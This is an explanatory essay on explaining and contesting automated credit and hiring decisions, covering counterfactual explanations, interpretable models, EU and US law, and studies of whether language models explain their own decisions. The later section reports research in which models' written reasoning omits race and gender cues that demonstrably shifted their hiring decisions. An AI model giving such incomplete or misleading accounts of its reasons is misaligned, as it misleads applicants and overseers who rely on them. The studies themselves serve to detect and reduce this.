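A lender can steer an explanation even without a special model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as developers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank answering a customer who suspects discrimination. The bank has no incentive to give real insight, and it chooses the explanation method and its settings, such as SHAP's comparison group or the distance measure for counterfactuals.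 Different choices can give different explanations that are all correct, so the customer has no grounds for calling any of them false. The paper concludes that such explanations can't provide the transparency lawmakers want. This applies more strongly to disputes over a refusal than to advice on getting the next loan.

Günther and colleagues cite two later papers, both from 2024, that make this problem worse. Sharma and colleagues study how to develop models that always come with harmless-looking explanations, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that auditing such explanations afterwards is hard. Günther and colleagues' own theorems show that the problem doesn't depend on particular methods or dishonest users, because a single explanation gives too little information about a complex model even if everyone involved is trying to help.

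### Stating where the advice holds

If the missing piece is knowledge about the model, the lender can supply it along with the explanation. This is the idea behind the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose. Their example for loans uses a decision tree trained on German credit records from the time of the Deutsche Mark. The card has four parts:

1. **The decision and the counterfactual.** The system refused the applicant because they have no savings, and it suggests opening a savings account and raising their savings to 100 DM.
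2. **Where the advice holds.** It stays valid as long as savings are above 100 DM and the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference.
3. **Where it may fail.** Changes in other features, such as the applicant's job or the number of people who depend on them, may lead to another refusal.
4. **Who else it applies to.** The system also refuses similar applicants who are under 26.5, have no checking account and have less than 100 DM in savings, and gives them the same advice.

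The second part is an interval counterfactual. The fourth applies the same idea to the applicant's starting point. Write x₀ for the applicant's case, x_C for the counterfactual and t for the threshold. The advice is stable around the input if there are limits l and u on either side of x₀ such that

f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)) for every x between l and u

Everyone within these limits is refused now and would be approved after making the same change. Günther and colleagues prove that, for continuous models, a counterfactual is informative if and only if it comes with either kind of region.

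Software can read the regions directly from a single decision tree, which it can't do for a network. It follows the path of questions to the counterfactual's region, collects the thresholds along the way, and puts them into a text template. Our two lenders would have to issue different cards. The first could write "any income of at least 50 with any balance of at least 8", and the rival "any income of at least 50 with a balance between 8 and 10". The applicant would know not to aim for a balance of 14 with the rival, and might ask why it penalises savings.

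The German card is less complete than it looks. A 26-year-old applicant who needs a year to save can't tell from it whether turning 27 would matter, because age appears only in the fourth part. The card also contains no promise that the lender will keep the same model. A region can also be too small for anyone to reach on purpose, although the applicant would at least find that out.

Günther and colleagues also designed a card for SHAP. It shows a doctor the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients, together with the largest and smallest change in the prediction when the software varies one feature, such as age. In one of their heart disease models, SHAP values rose with age among the patients most similar to one patient, but increasing that patient's age lowered the predicted risk. The card would show a wide gap between the largest and smallest change, a sign that the doctor should not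 read the plot as the effect of ageing.

Nobody has yet tested whether people understand these cards better than plain explanations, and the results for interval counterfactuals were mixed. The cards do have an advantage if the lender can't be trusted. A region commits the lender to approving every applicant inside it, whereas a point counterfactual covers only one case, so a single refused applicant from the region is enough to prove the card wrong. However, the lender still decides which counterfactual to put on the card.

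### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do great harm, and that developers should build interpretable models instead. An applicant who has the first lender's formula can work out how a balance of 14, a new job, or both together would affect the decision. They can also see the rival's penalty and object to it. Because they can read the model directly, they don't need a separate explanation that might be unfaithful to it. However, the lender has to disclose the formula, which makes the model easier to game.

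The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, and Krishna and colleagues repeat the common view that deep networks often beat simpler models. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) disputes that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and argues that most developers never try to build an interpretable model of equal accuracy. The pneumonia project from the 1990s supports the objection, because its neural networks clearly beat logistic regression. But logistic regression is one of the simplest readable models, so a better one might have closed some of the gap. Slack and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 80% to 72% when they used a much smaller network to resist manipulation. That result is weak evidence about readable models, because nobody can read the smaller network either.

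These results don't give a general estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, and the loss probably differs from one dataset to the next. A lender can measure it by training both kinds of model on its own records. But comparing accuracy alone leaves out the errors that applicants get corrected, so a less accurate readable model could still leave fewer wrong decisions in place. In an invented example, the black box gets 50 out of 1,000 decisions wrong and the readable model gets 60 wrong. If applicants get five of the black box's errors corrected and 20 of the readable model's, 45 wrong decisions remain with the black box and 40 with the readable model.

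For loans based on a table of facts, I see no good reason for a lender not to try a readable model first.

Choosing a readable model over a black box is harder when the input is free text, such as letters and case files. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that Rudin wrote when developers could still choose between the two, and that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes using the language model only to read the documents and suggest values for a fixed list of variables, such as employment status and income. A Bayesian network, a diagram of how the variables depend on each other with a probability attached to each link, then computes the conclusion from these values. Experts specify the network in advance, so a person can dispute a particular value or link.

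So far this is a design with a worked scenario about benefit claims, and Leonelli describes the step from language to variables as unsolved. If the language model misreads a bank statement and enters a balance of 4 instead of 9, the network will calculate correctly from the wrong figure, but the applicant could see that figure. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) aims instead to make the language model itself interpretable, on the grounds that explanations added after ordinary training come with no guarantee, because nobody trained the model to support them.

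## Can an explanation help a person challenge a wrong decision?

A refused applicant who believes the lender made a mistake has to persuade it to review the decision. European law gives people a right to challenge such decisions, and recent rulings have tied that right to an explanation. But an explanation can satisfy the law and still give the applicant little to use in a challenge.

### What the law requires

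The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 covers decisions that seriously affect a person and rest "solely on automated processing". Where the law allows such decisions, people can generally demand human intervention, give their point of view, and contest the result. Under Article 15, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, but two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have largely settled the question.

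The first ruling, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that calculates credit scores. According to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, explains that the Court relied on the German court's account, in which lenders nearly always refused applicants with poor scores. Without this ruling, the scoring company could have said that it only supplied a number, and the bank could have said that it didn't know how the number was calculated.

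The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began with a phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the information it gave her, including the score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, so the Austrian court suspected it was untrue.

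The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them was made, mainly so that they can contest it. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow it.

The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but it doesn't make every counterfactual sufficient. The person must also be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, and "you would have got the loan with a balance of 8" mentions only one feature. CK's first problem was different, because she needed to find out whether the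 company had really used the score it showed her.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose much more, including the formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which the company treats different data alike. The expert also wanted it to disclose other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. A short explanation is easier to understand, but CK couldn't have checked it without this kind of material.

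Companies often object that such material is a trade secret. The CJEU requires them to give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law can't exclude access in every case involving a trade secret. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access* reports a March 2026 ruling that a company may refuse a request made solely to seek compensation, which is a different purpose from finding out why a loan was refused.

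From 20 November 2026, the Consumer Credit Directive also entitles borrowers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment, including its logic, significance and effects. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the directive applies whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve the model's output. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only where no other EU law already provides one. Górski concludes that refused borrowers have to rely on the directive instead.

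The law is still vague about what these explanations must contain. Before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, courts in Amsterdam and Austria had accepted that companies need to disclose only the weights that apply across all cases. Those weights fully explain our first lender's decisions. But for the two-unit network, a single average weight for income would hide that extra income lowers some applicants' scores.

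In the United States, lenders that refuse an applicant must give specific reasons, such as a high ratio of debt to income. In May 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars on how this duty applies to complex algorithms, but the duty itself comes from statute. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) considers the American rules among the most developed in the world. Even so, an applicant can't tell from the reasons whether the lender calculated the ratio correctly, or whether correcting a disputed debt would have changed the outcome.

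### What makes a decision wrong?

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactuals would help people exercise their right to contest, because they reveal which facts about a person contributed to the decision. In a passage that Huang and Grote quote, they promised "greater protection for the data subject than currently envisioned by the GDPR". Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, object that this leaves out when such a challenge ought to succeed. To answer that, they distinguish two ways in which a decision can be correct:

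normatively correct decision = approve if the applicant would in fact repay, otherwise refuse

epistemically correct decision = approve if p(x) > τ, otherwise refuse

Here p(x) is the true chance of repayment for people with features x, and τ is the lender's chosen threshold. The lender doesn't know p(x) or whether the applicant will repay, so it bases its decision on the model's estimate of p, calculated from the applicant's file, including any mistakes the file contains.

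Suppose the lender requires a chance of repayment above 80%, and 75% of the people with a certain income and balance repay. Refusing all of them is epistemically correct, but refusing the three out of four who would have repaid is normatively wrong. If 85% of them repay but the model estimates 75%, refusing them is epistemically wrong, because the lender has broken its own rule.

Both definitions rely on standards the lender already accepts. The applicant only has to argue that the lender misjudged them by those standards, not that an 80% threshold is too strict. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach partly because most disputes never reach a court, so the applicant has to convince the lender. They leave aside complaints that the lender's standards are unjust, although people can contest decisions on those grounds too.

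### An applicant who should have asked for more

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records and looked for the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. This applicant had asked to borrow 1,344, and the tree would have approved a request for 1,382. Most people would find this absurd, since a larger loan is normally harder to repay. It looks like an ideal case for a complaint, but the argument doesn't get the applicant as far as they might hope:

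1. The applicant says that two people who differ only by 38 in the amount requested should get the same decision. Assume that this is right.
2. The tree treats the two requests differently, so one of its decisions must be wrong.
3. The mistake could be the refusal at 1,344, but it could equally be the approval at 1,382.

The bank can therefore accept the whole argument and reply that it should have refused both requests. The paper proves more generally that if a counterfactual conflicts with a correct intuition that similar people deserve the same decision, a decision somewhere nearby is epistemically wrong, but it may not be the one the applicant received. The same holds for anchors that conflict with a sound rule about what justifies approval.

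Feature attributions can establish even less. In one of the paper's invented examples, each applicant has a single feature between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and the lender's threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate rises to 1 when the feature is 0.5, then falls, reaching 0.8 when the feature is 0.6. At that point, LIME would correctly report that a higher value lowers the model's estimate, even though it means the applicant is more likely to repay. Yet the lender correctly approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, despite the model's wrong estimates.

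All of this assumes the intuition is correct, and it may not be. A lender can properly refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the 18-year-old can legally take out a loan. An exceptionally high income can also be a bad sign if it comes from irregular self-employment.

The tree's overall record is a better reason to doubt its decision on the 1,344 loan than the counterfactual is. The tree judged 68% of the test applicants correctly, whereas approving everybody would have been correct for 70%. The paper's error rates imply that it refused about 70 of the 200 test applicants, of whom about 37 were good risks. The researchers deliberately let the tree grow too complex and picked the most striking counterfactual they could find, so the case shows what can happen rather than what banks normally do.

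The applicant may also be asking only for a review, not a reversal. Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to start a review. If the applicant was only 38 away from approval, that seems a good enough reason for a loan officer to open the file. But as Freiesleben and colleagues note, most models make errors somewhere, so a bank that reviewed every odd counterfactual could spend much of its time rechecking sound decisions.

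### When the counterfactual names a forbidden reason

A counterfactual that involves a forbidden reason, such as race, gives the applicant grounds for complaint even if the model predicted their behaviour correctly. Huang and Grote argue that people should be able to rely on any such counterfactual, not just the nearest one, which requires the smallest change. Suppose an employer's model rejected an applicant but would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. If software reports only the smallest change, he may never learn that his race affected the decision.

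A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Checking every possibility therefore means testing combinations of changes, and the work grows quickly with the number of features. Three yes-or-no features give seven combinations, and ten give 1,023.

To challenge some decisions, people also need facts that no counterfactual contains. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. It would have helped him to know the counterfactual, that a better test result would have got him an interview. But he also had to connect the result to his illness and use reports from earlier jobs to show that the illness didn't affect his work. Another applicant with the same test result and the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

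Unstable explanations make it even harder to compare cases. Sovrano and colleagues rated common explanation methods from one to five on properties relevant to the AI Act. They gave DiCE, which offers several diverse counterfactuals, a five for mentioning only features that matter but a one for stability. These scores are their own judgements, based on the literature. If the stability score is right, two nearly identical applicants could receive quite different explanations, and neither could tell whether the lender had treated them differently.

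### Three kinds of evidence that could reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose looking beyond explanations to evidence that should change the lender's mind. The first kind is predictive multiplicity, where models that are about equally accurate make different predictions about the same person. This can happen because training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from.

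Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, of which 60 refuse an applicant and 40 approve. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, 60 models are wrong about this person. If refusal is correct, 40 are wrong. The paper's theorem generalises this:

chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about a person ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

So the lender had at least a 40% chance of choosing a model that misjudges this applicant. This doesn't mean that the refusal has at least a 40% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is correct, the mistaken models are the 40 that approve, and the lender isn't using one of those. The applicant has again learned that there is an error somewhere, this time among the models instead of among similar people.

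The disagreement is still useful, because it shows that the outcome depended on a choice the lender has no reason for. That is a strong argument for letting a person decide the case. But agreement among models doesn't prove that a decision is right. A hundred models trained on the same hospital records might all wrongly learn that asthma protects against pneumonia. The lender could also choose which models to count, so the researchers want it to draw them at random, without regard to the applicant.

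Errors in the data are the second and most straightforward kind of evidence. A credit history may contain duplicate entries, or a court judgment against someone else with the same name. If the applicant proves the correct figure and the model would have approved them with it, the lender can defend the refusal only by rejecting its own model's decision. The applicant with the out-of-date balance is in this position.

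Huang and Grote point out that counterfactuals are a clumsy way to find mistakes in an applicant's file, because the explanation may be about a feature that the bank recorded correctly. It would be simpler to show applicants their files and ask whether the entries are correct.

The third kind is overruling evidence, which is relevant facts that the model did not use. If software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The accusation may have been reasonable given the submitted text alone, but not given the drafts as well. Likewise, the vegan patient Yaojun's blood disorder would be overruling evidence in a dispute over a fatigue prediction.

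This rests on the philosophical principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues add a theorem that ideal predictions based on more evidence never lead to more normatively wrong decisions on average. However, the theorem counts all wrong decisions equally, so it can fail unless the threshold is 50%.

Suppose the lender requires a chance of repayment above 80%, and 85% of 1,000 similar applicants would repay. It approves them all, and 150 default. New evidence then divides them into two groups of 500. In the first group 95% would repay, and in the second 75% would. The lender now refuses the second group, including 375 people who would have repaid, and 25 people in the first group default. Wrong decisions rise from 150 to 400, but the lender still gains. An 80% threshold makes sense if a default costs the lender four times as much as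 refusing someone who would have repaid. If each such refusal costs one unit, the lender's losses fall from 600 units to 475. More evidence therefore helps the lender reduce its losses, but it can also lead to more wrongful refusals.

A lender's model rarely includes the new facts, so the applicant has to explain why they matter, and the two sides end up negotiating. Applicants also tend to submit only the facts that help them, and a loan officer has to allow for this.

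Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express their point of view could cover new facts, and the right to "meaningful information" could cover disagreement between models. They also cite a recital under which organisations should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. Recitals are introductory passages that guide the interpretation of EU law but aren't binding. The argument is strongest for wrong data, because the GDPR also gives people the right to see their data and have mistakes corrected. It is weakest for predictive multiplicity, because a duty to train and compare many models goes well beyond the concise explanation that the CJEU described.

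### Letting people test the model

An applicant who finds a mistake in their file still needs to know whether it affected the decision. They could find out by running the model again with the correct figure. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people this kind of "what-if" access for a limited number of inputs. Günther and colleagues prove that one explanation reveals little about a complex model, but this matters less here because the applicant is asking about one case, which a single query can answer.

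Huang and Grote similarly propose letting people choose their own counterfactuals and test several of them. This takes the choice of explanation away from the lender, which might otherwise pick one that hides its mistakes. It also lets people use knowledge that only they have. Behm could have tested the effect of his personality score, and then of his race.

Institutions have to limit the number of queries, because enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private information about other people. Applicants may then waste the few attempts they get. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with unexplained headaches who knows everything about their own habits but not which ones are relevant. A good doctor knows what to ask, and Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge could do the same for applicants. This would be expensive,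 as they admit, and counterfactuals had appealed to institutions partly because they were cheap.

Stewart turns the idea into a detailed procedure for what the paper calls counterfactual interrogation:

1. After an unfavourable decision, the person has 30 days to ask for access.
2. They submit up to 50 altered versions of their data to the same version of the model that judged them.
3. The system returns scores but doesn't reveal its workings.
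4. The person can appeal if a change that shouldn't matter reverses the decision, or moves them by more than 15 percentile points in the ranking.
5. The organisation must then justify the difference or correct the decision.

In the paper's example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her year of graduation from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer now has to explain why a graduation date should matter so much, although she hasn't proved that it should hire her. This is better evidence than the odd counterfactual about the 1,344 loan because it suggests that her age is a likely reason for the rejection, and an employer would struggle to defend that reason.

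Stewart argues that a limit of 50 queries would stop people from mapping the model, which may be true of a complicated network but not of a simple formula. Three suitable scores are enough to work out our first lender's two weights and its constant, and 50 are enough for a weighted sum of 49 features. Lenders that use simple models would have to accept that applicants could reconstruct those models. An organisation could also cheat by making its system behave well only during tests, so Stewart calls for unannounced audits and penalties like those for rigging emissions tests.

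To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases with a result, people who had some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people without it won 1 of 11. Four people without access had received detailed explanations, and all four lost.

These figures can't show that access causes success, as the paper acknowledges. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and plaintiffs with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. A single researcher classified all the cases and, when in doubt, recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system. Since such plaintiffs already had a better case, this rule alone could produce some of the difference. Two of the paper's tables also disagree on how many cases were lost. The finding that evidence isn't always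 enough is more secure. In all six cases against online platforms, the plaintiffs had full access and still lost, because American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

### Explanation and justification

Górski argues that even better technical explanations would not provide what the law should demand, which is the reasons that support a decision rather than an account of how it was reached. A court judgment sets out the facts, the relevant rules, and an argument that leads from them to the result. The judge does not have to describe the mental process behind it. Górski thinks that a bank should justify its decisions in the same way, and that weights and attributions written for developers create only a "regulatory fiction" of transparency.

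Górski compares a credit score to an expert's testimony. A Polish court usually follows its experts, but it can't justify a judgment just by saying that an expert decided the matter. In the same way, a bank that relies on a score would have to explain why the score is relevant to this loan and how it fits with the rest of the file. Our refused applicant might then read that the bank's policy requires savings to cover a certain number of repayments and that a balance of 4 is too low. They could check the balance, dispute the policy, or point to savings elsewhere without knowing anything about the model.

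This is closer to what people need in a dispute than a list of SHAP values, and it fits Müller's observation that refused applicants want reasons as well as causes. But the bank could write a plausible justification that had nothing to do with why it refused the applicant. A judge's stated reasons can also differ from the real ones, but a higher court can at least test whether those stated reasons support the judgment. If the model refused the applicant because of their postcode, a justification about savings would hide the fact they most needed.

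The CJEU guards against this by requiring an account of the procedure and principles *actually applied*. An applicant therefore needs both a true account of what the model did and a reason why it was acceptable to treat them that way. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, supported by a layer of logical rules, but warns that such models present false information as fact. False explanations also occur without language models, as when Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a very good score to explain why she couldn't have a €10 phone contract.

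## Can language models explain the decisions they make?

Language models can make a decision as well as write a justification for it. Karvonen and Marks (2025) report in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that LinkedIn and Indeed, job sites that process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles, have deployed such models in hiring.

In 2025, staff at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting project of the Trump administration, used ChatGPT to identify humanities grants to cancel. Fortune (2026) quotes their prompt, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The reply had to begin with "Yes." or "No.", add a brief explanation, and stay under 120 characters. In May 2026, a federal judge found the cancellations unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in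 Cutting $100 Million* (2026). The court also found that officials had given ChatGPT only cursory descriptions of the grants and relied heavily on the rationales it generated, according to the legal blog SDNY Blog. Such explanations are very easy to produce, but even a fluent one doesn't show what led the model to answer "Yes."

### What changes when the input is text

Our first lender's formula has two features, so an explanation only has to separate the effects of income and balance. When a language model reads a résumé, any word in the résumé or the employer's instructions might affect the answer, including the applicant's name or a hobby. There are far too many possible edits to try them all, and no obvious way to decide which is the smallest. Many language models also generate words partly at random, so the same résumé can get a yes one time and a no the next.

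Removing names from résumés can still leave clues to ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 neutral résumés without names, adding languages, hobbies and volunteering that hinted at one of four ethnicities in Singapore and one of two genders. The 18 models they tested could often infer both, and tended to favour the variants that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men.

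Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. Tan and colleagues found that it may increase bias. Karvonen and Marks gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in the race or gender suggested by the candidate's name. When the prompt described Meta's company culture and asked for only a yes or no, three commercial models favoured Black candidates over White candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

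### Does the stated reason predict other answers?

Researchers can test whether a language model's explanation of its answer helps a reader predict how the model will answer altered versions of the input, a property called counterfactual simulatability. This test doesn't require knowing the model's true reasons, which nobody can look up and compare with the stated ones.

Suppose a model turns Daniel down for an interview and gives the reason that the job requires five years of accounting experience and he has three. A reader uses this reason to predict the model's answers to four altered résumés, and then someone runs the model on each résumé to check the predictions.

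| Change to the résumé | Prediction from the explanation | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Six years of experience instead of three | Interview | Interview |
| Four years of experience instead of three | Refuse | Refuse |
| Rowing removed from the hobbies | Refuse | Refuse |
| Name changed from Daniel to Danielle | Refuse | Interview |

Three of the four predictions are right, so the explanation has a precision of 75%. The explanation was accurate about experience, but it led the reader to expect that the name would make no difference.

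*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this test to free-text explanations. In one of its examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility were almost uncorrelated with its precision (a correlation of about 0.01). Training a model to write explanations people approve of may therefore not make them any more predictive.

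Precision alone doesn't show that the explanation helped. A reader who knew only that the model had refused Daniel might have predicted four more refusals and got two right. Later studies subtract this baseline. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

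For Daniel's explanation this is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, so it removed half of the reader's errors.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models read short profiles and judged, for example, whether an employee would soon leave or whether a patient had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted how each model would judge similar profiles from the same datasets, which differed from the originals in one or two facts. Explanations from all 18 models made these predictions more accurate, with a normalised gain of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

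For roughly 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Other language models made these gains from explanations, and people may gain less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Seeing the question a second time could alone account for a two-point gain in accuracy. In the same study, AI judges improved by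 about 15 or 30 points depending on the judge, although they were given explanations from more models. On the questions that people also answered, the AI and human predictions matched only about 60% of the time.

AI predictors can also score well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers. On several datasets, the predictors were right more than 70% of the time when given only the task and the label names, and explanations usually added little. They seemed mostly to solve the task themselves and predict that the classifier would give the same answer. Subtracting a baseline, as Mayne and colleagues did, keeps this shortcut from being counted as a benefit of the explanation, but it can't show whether a rejected applicant would learn as much from the explanation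 as an AI predictor does.

### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

A rejected applicant could also ask the model directly what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models this way, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, and each dataset contained every possible combination of their values, for a total of between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers ran each model on every case, so they knew exactly where its decision boundary lay.

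When asked for a change that would reverse their decision, the models nearly always gave one that worked. On the income task, 97% of the changes did. But the changes were much larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house cost more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the answers were the smallest change that would work.

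The researchers then asked for the smallest change and explained in the prompt how to measure distance. The models now made changes that were too small, and on the income task the share that worked fell to 36%. Across all tasks, 14.9% of the answers were exactly right, and no model got above 32% on any task.

Suppose a language model judges loan applicants exactly as our first lender does. The refused applicant needs a balance of 8 to be approved. If we ask the model for any change that would lead to approval, it might suggest an income of 200 and a balance of 50, which is true but useless. If we ask for the smallest change, it might suggest a balance of 5, but an applicant who saved up to 5 would be refused again.

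Random variation in the models' decisions didn't cause the failures, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, the model the team checked. When the team reworded the income question 50 times, 91% of the changes that had failed before failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic wasn't the main problem either, since o3 compared distances perfectly in a separate test but still failed at the task. A more likely cause is that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote about the decision as if some other model had made it. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would say in another conversation.

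Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results with text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. Ten open models from two families edited film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse their own classifications. Each doubling of a model's size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points, whereas Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with general ability. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can reverse its verdict on a review by replacing "terrible" with "great", without knowing how much change is enough. But decisions about loans often depend on amounts, as in the 2025 experiment. Neither study used models released in 2026, so current ones may do better.

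Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important, but overall they reversed the decision less often. A developer who judged the edits by how sensible they looked would have chosen the worse method.

A company can avoid false counterfactuals by testing each one before showing it to anyone. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model proposes an edit, the classifier is run on it, and failed edits go back to the model with feedback until one works or the attempts run out. When Llama 3.3 70B edited news articles to change a classifier's choice of topic, 42% of its edits worked with a simple prompt and 90% worked with the loop and written feedback. The successful edits also differed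 more from the original articles. In this experiment the language model explained a separate, smaller classifier, but a company could check a model's counterfactuals about itself in the same way.

### Reasons that leave out the cue

The hiring experiments show that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that affected its decision. Karvonen and Marks examined settings where three commercial models made significantly biased decisions, and searched the models' reasoning for references to race or gender. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any. They then examined a version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained to reason at length before answering. It recommended interviews for Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than for White and male ones. For 63 résumés, changing the name reversed the decision, and none of the reasoning acknowledged race or gender.

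Chance may explain some of those reversals, but not a consistent gap of ten points. A White man the model turned down would have read a neutral-sounding reason and found nothing to object to. The reason might even have been true but incomplete, like Daniel's lack of experience.

In a 2026 study of income predictions, however, Mayne and colleagues found that changing a person's race, sex or age made an explanation no more likely to mislead than changing other facts. This may differ from the hiring results because the hiring prompts included an instruction not to discriminate, whereas nothing about predicting income from census data discourages a model from mentioning sex. Neither study tested this explanation for the difference.

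Developers can train models to explain themselves better. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simple reward. The researchers add or change a factor in the prompt and check whether the decision changes. They reward the model for mentioning the factor in its explanation if it changed the decision and for leaving it out if it didn't, so the model can't reliably earn the reward by mentioning everything.

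In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on a wider range of behaviour. Their software finds odd responses in real conversations and edits the prompts to discover the cause. For example, the model Gemma 3 27B misread a function in a computer program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the software renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The team trained two other models on thousands of such results, and both became much better at predicting whether an edit would change their own behaviour. But they did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversation and had no special training. Training a model to write full explanations had mixed results, and strong AI models often made worse predictions after reading the explanations.

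It's still unclear whether a model has any private knowledge of its own workings. In the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own explanations beat those that other models wrote for the same answers, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) also found an advantage. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same data about one of them, both predicted that model's behaviour equally well. For a rejected applicant, whether somebody has tested the explanation therefore matters more than which model wrote it.

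### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also skip the written explanation and examine the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. For the refused loan applicant, both hidden units in our small network had an activation of 1. A large language model produces thousands of activations at each layer for every word or part of a word, and individual activations may not mean anything to a person.

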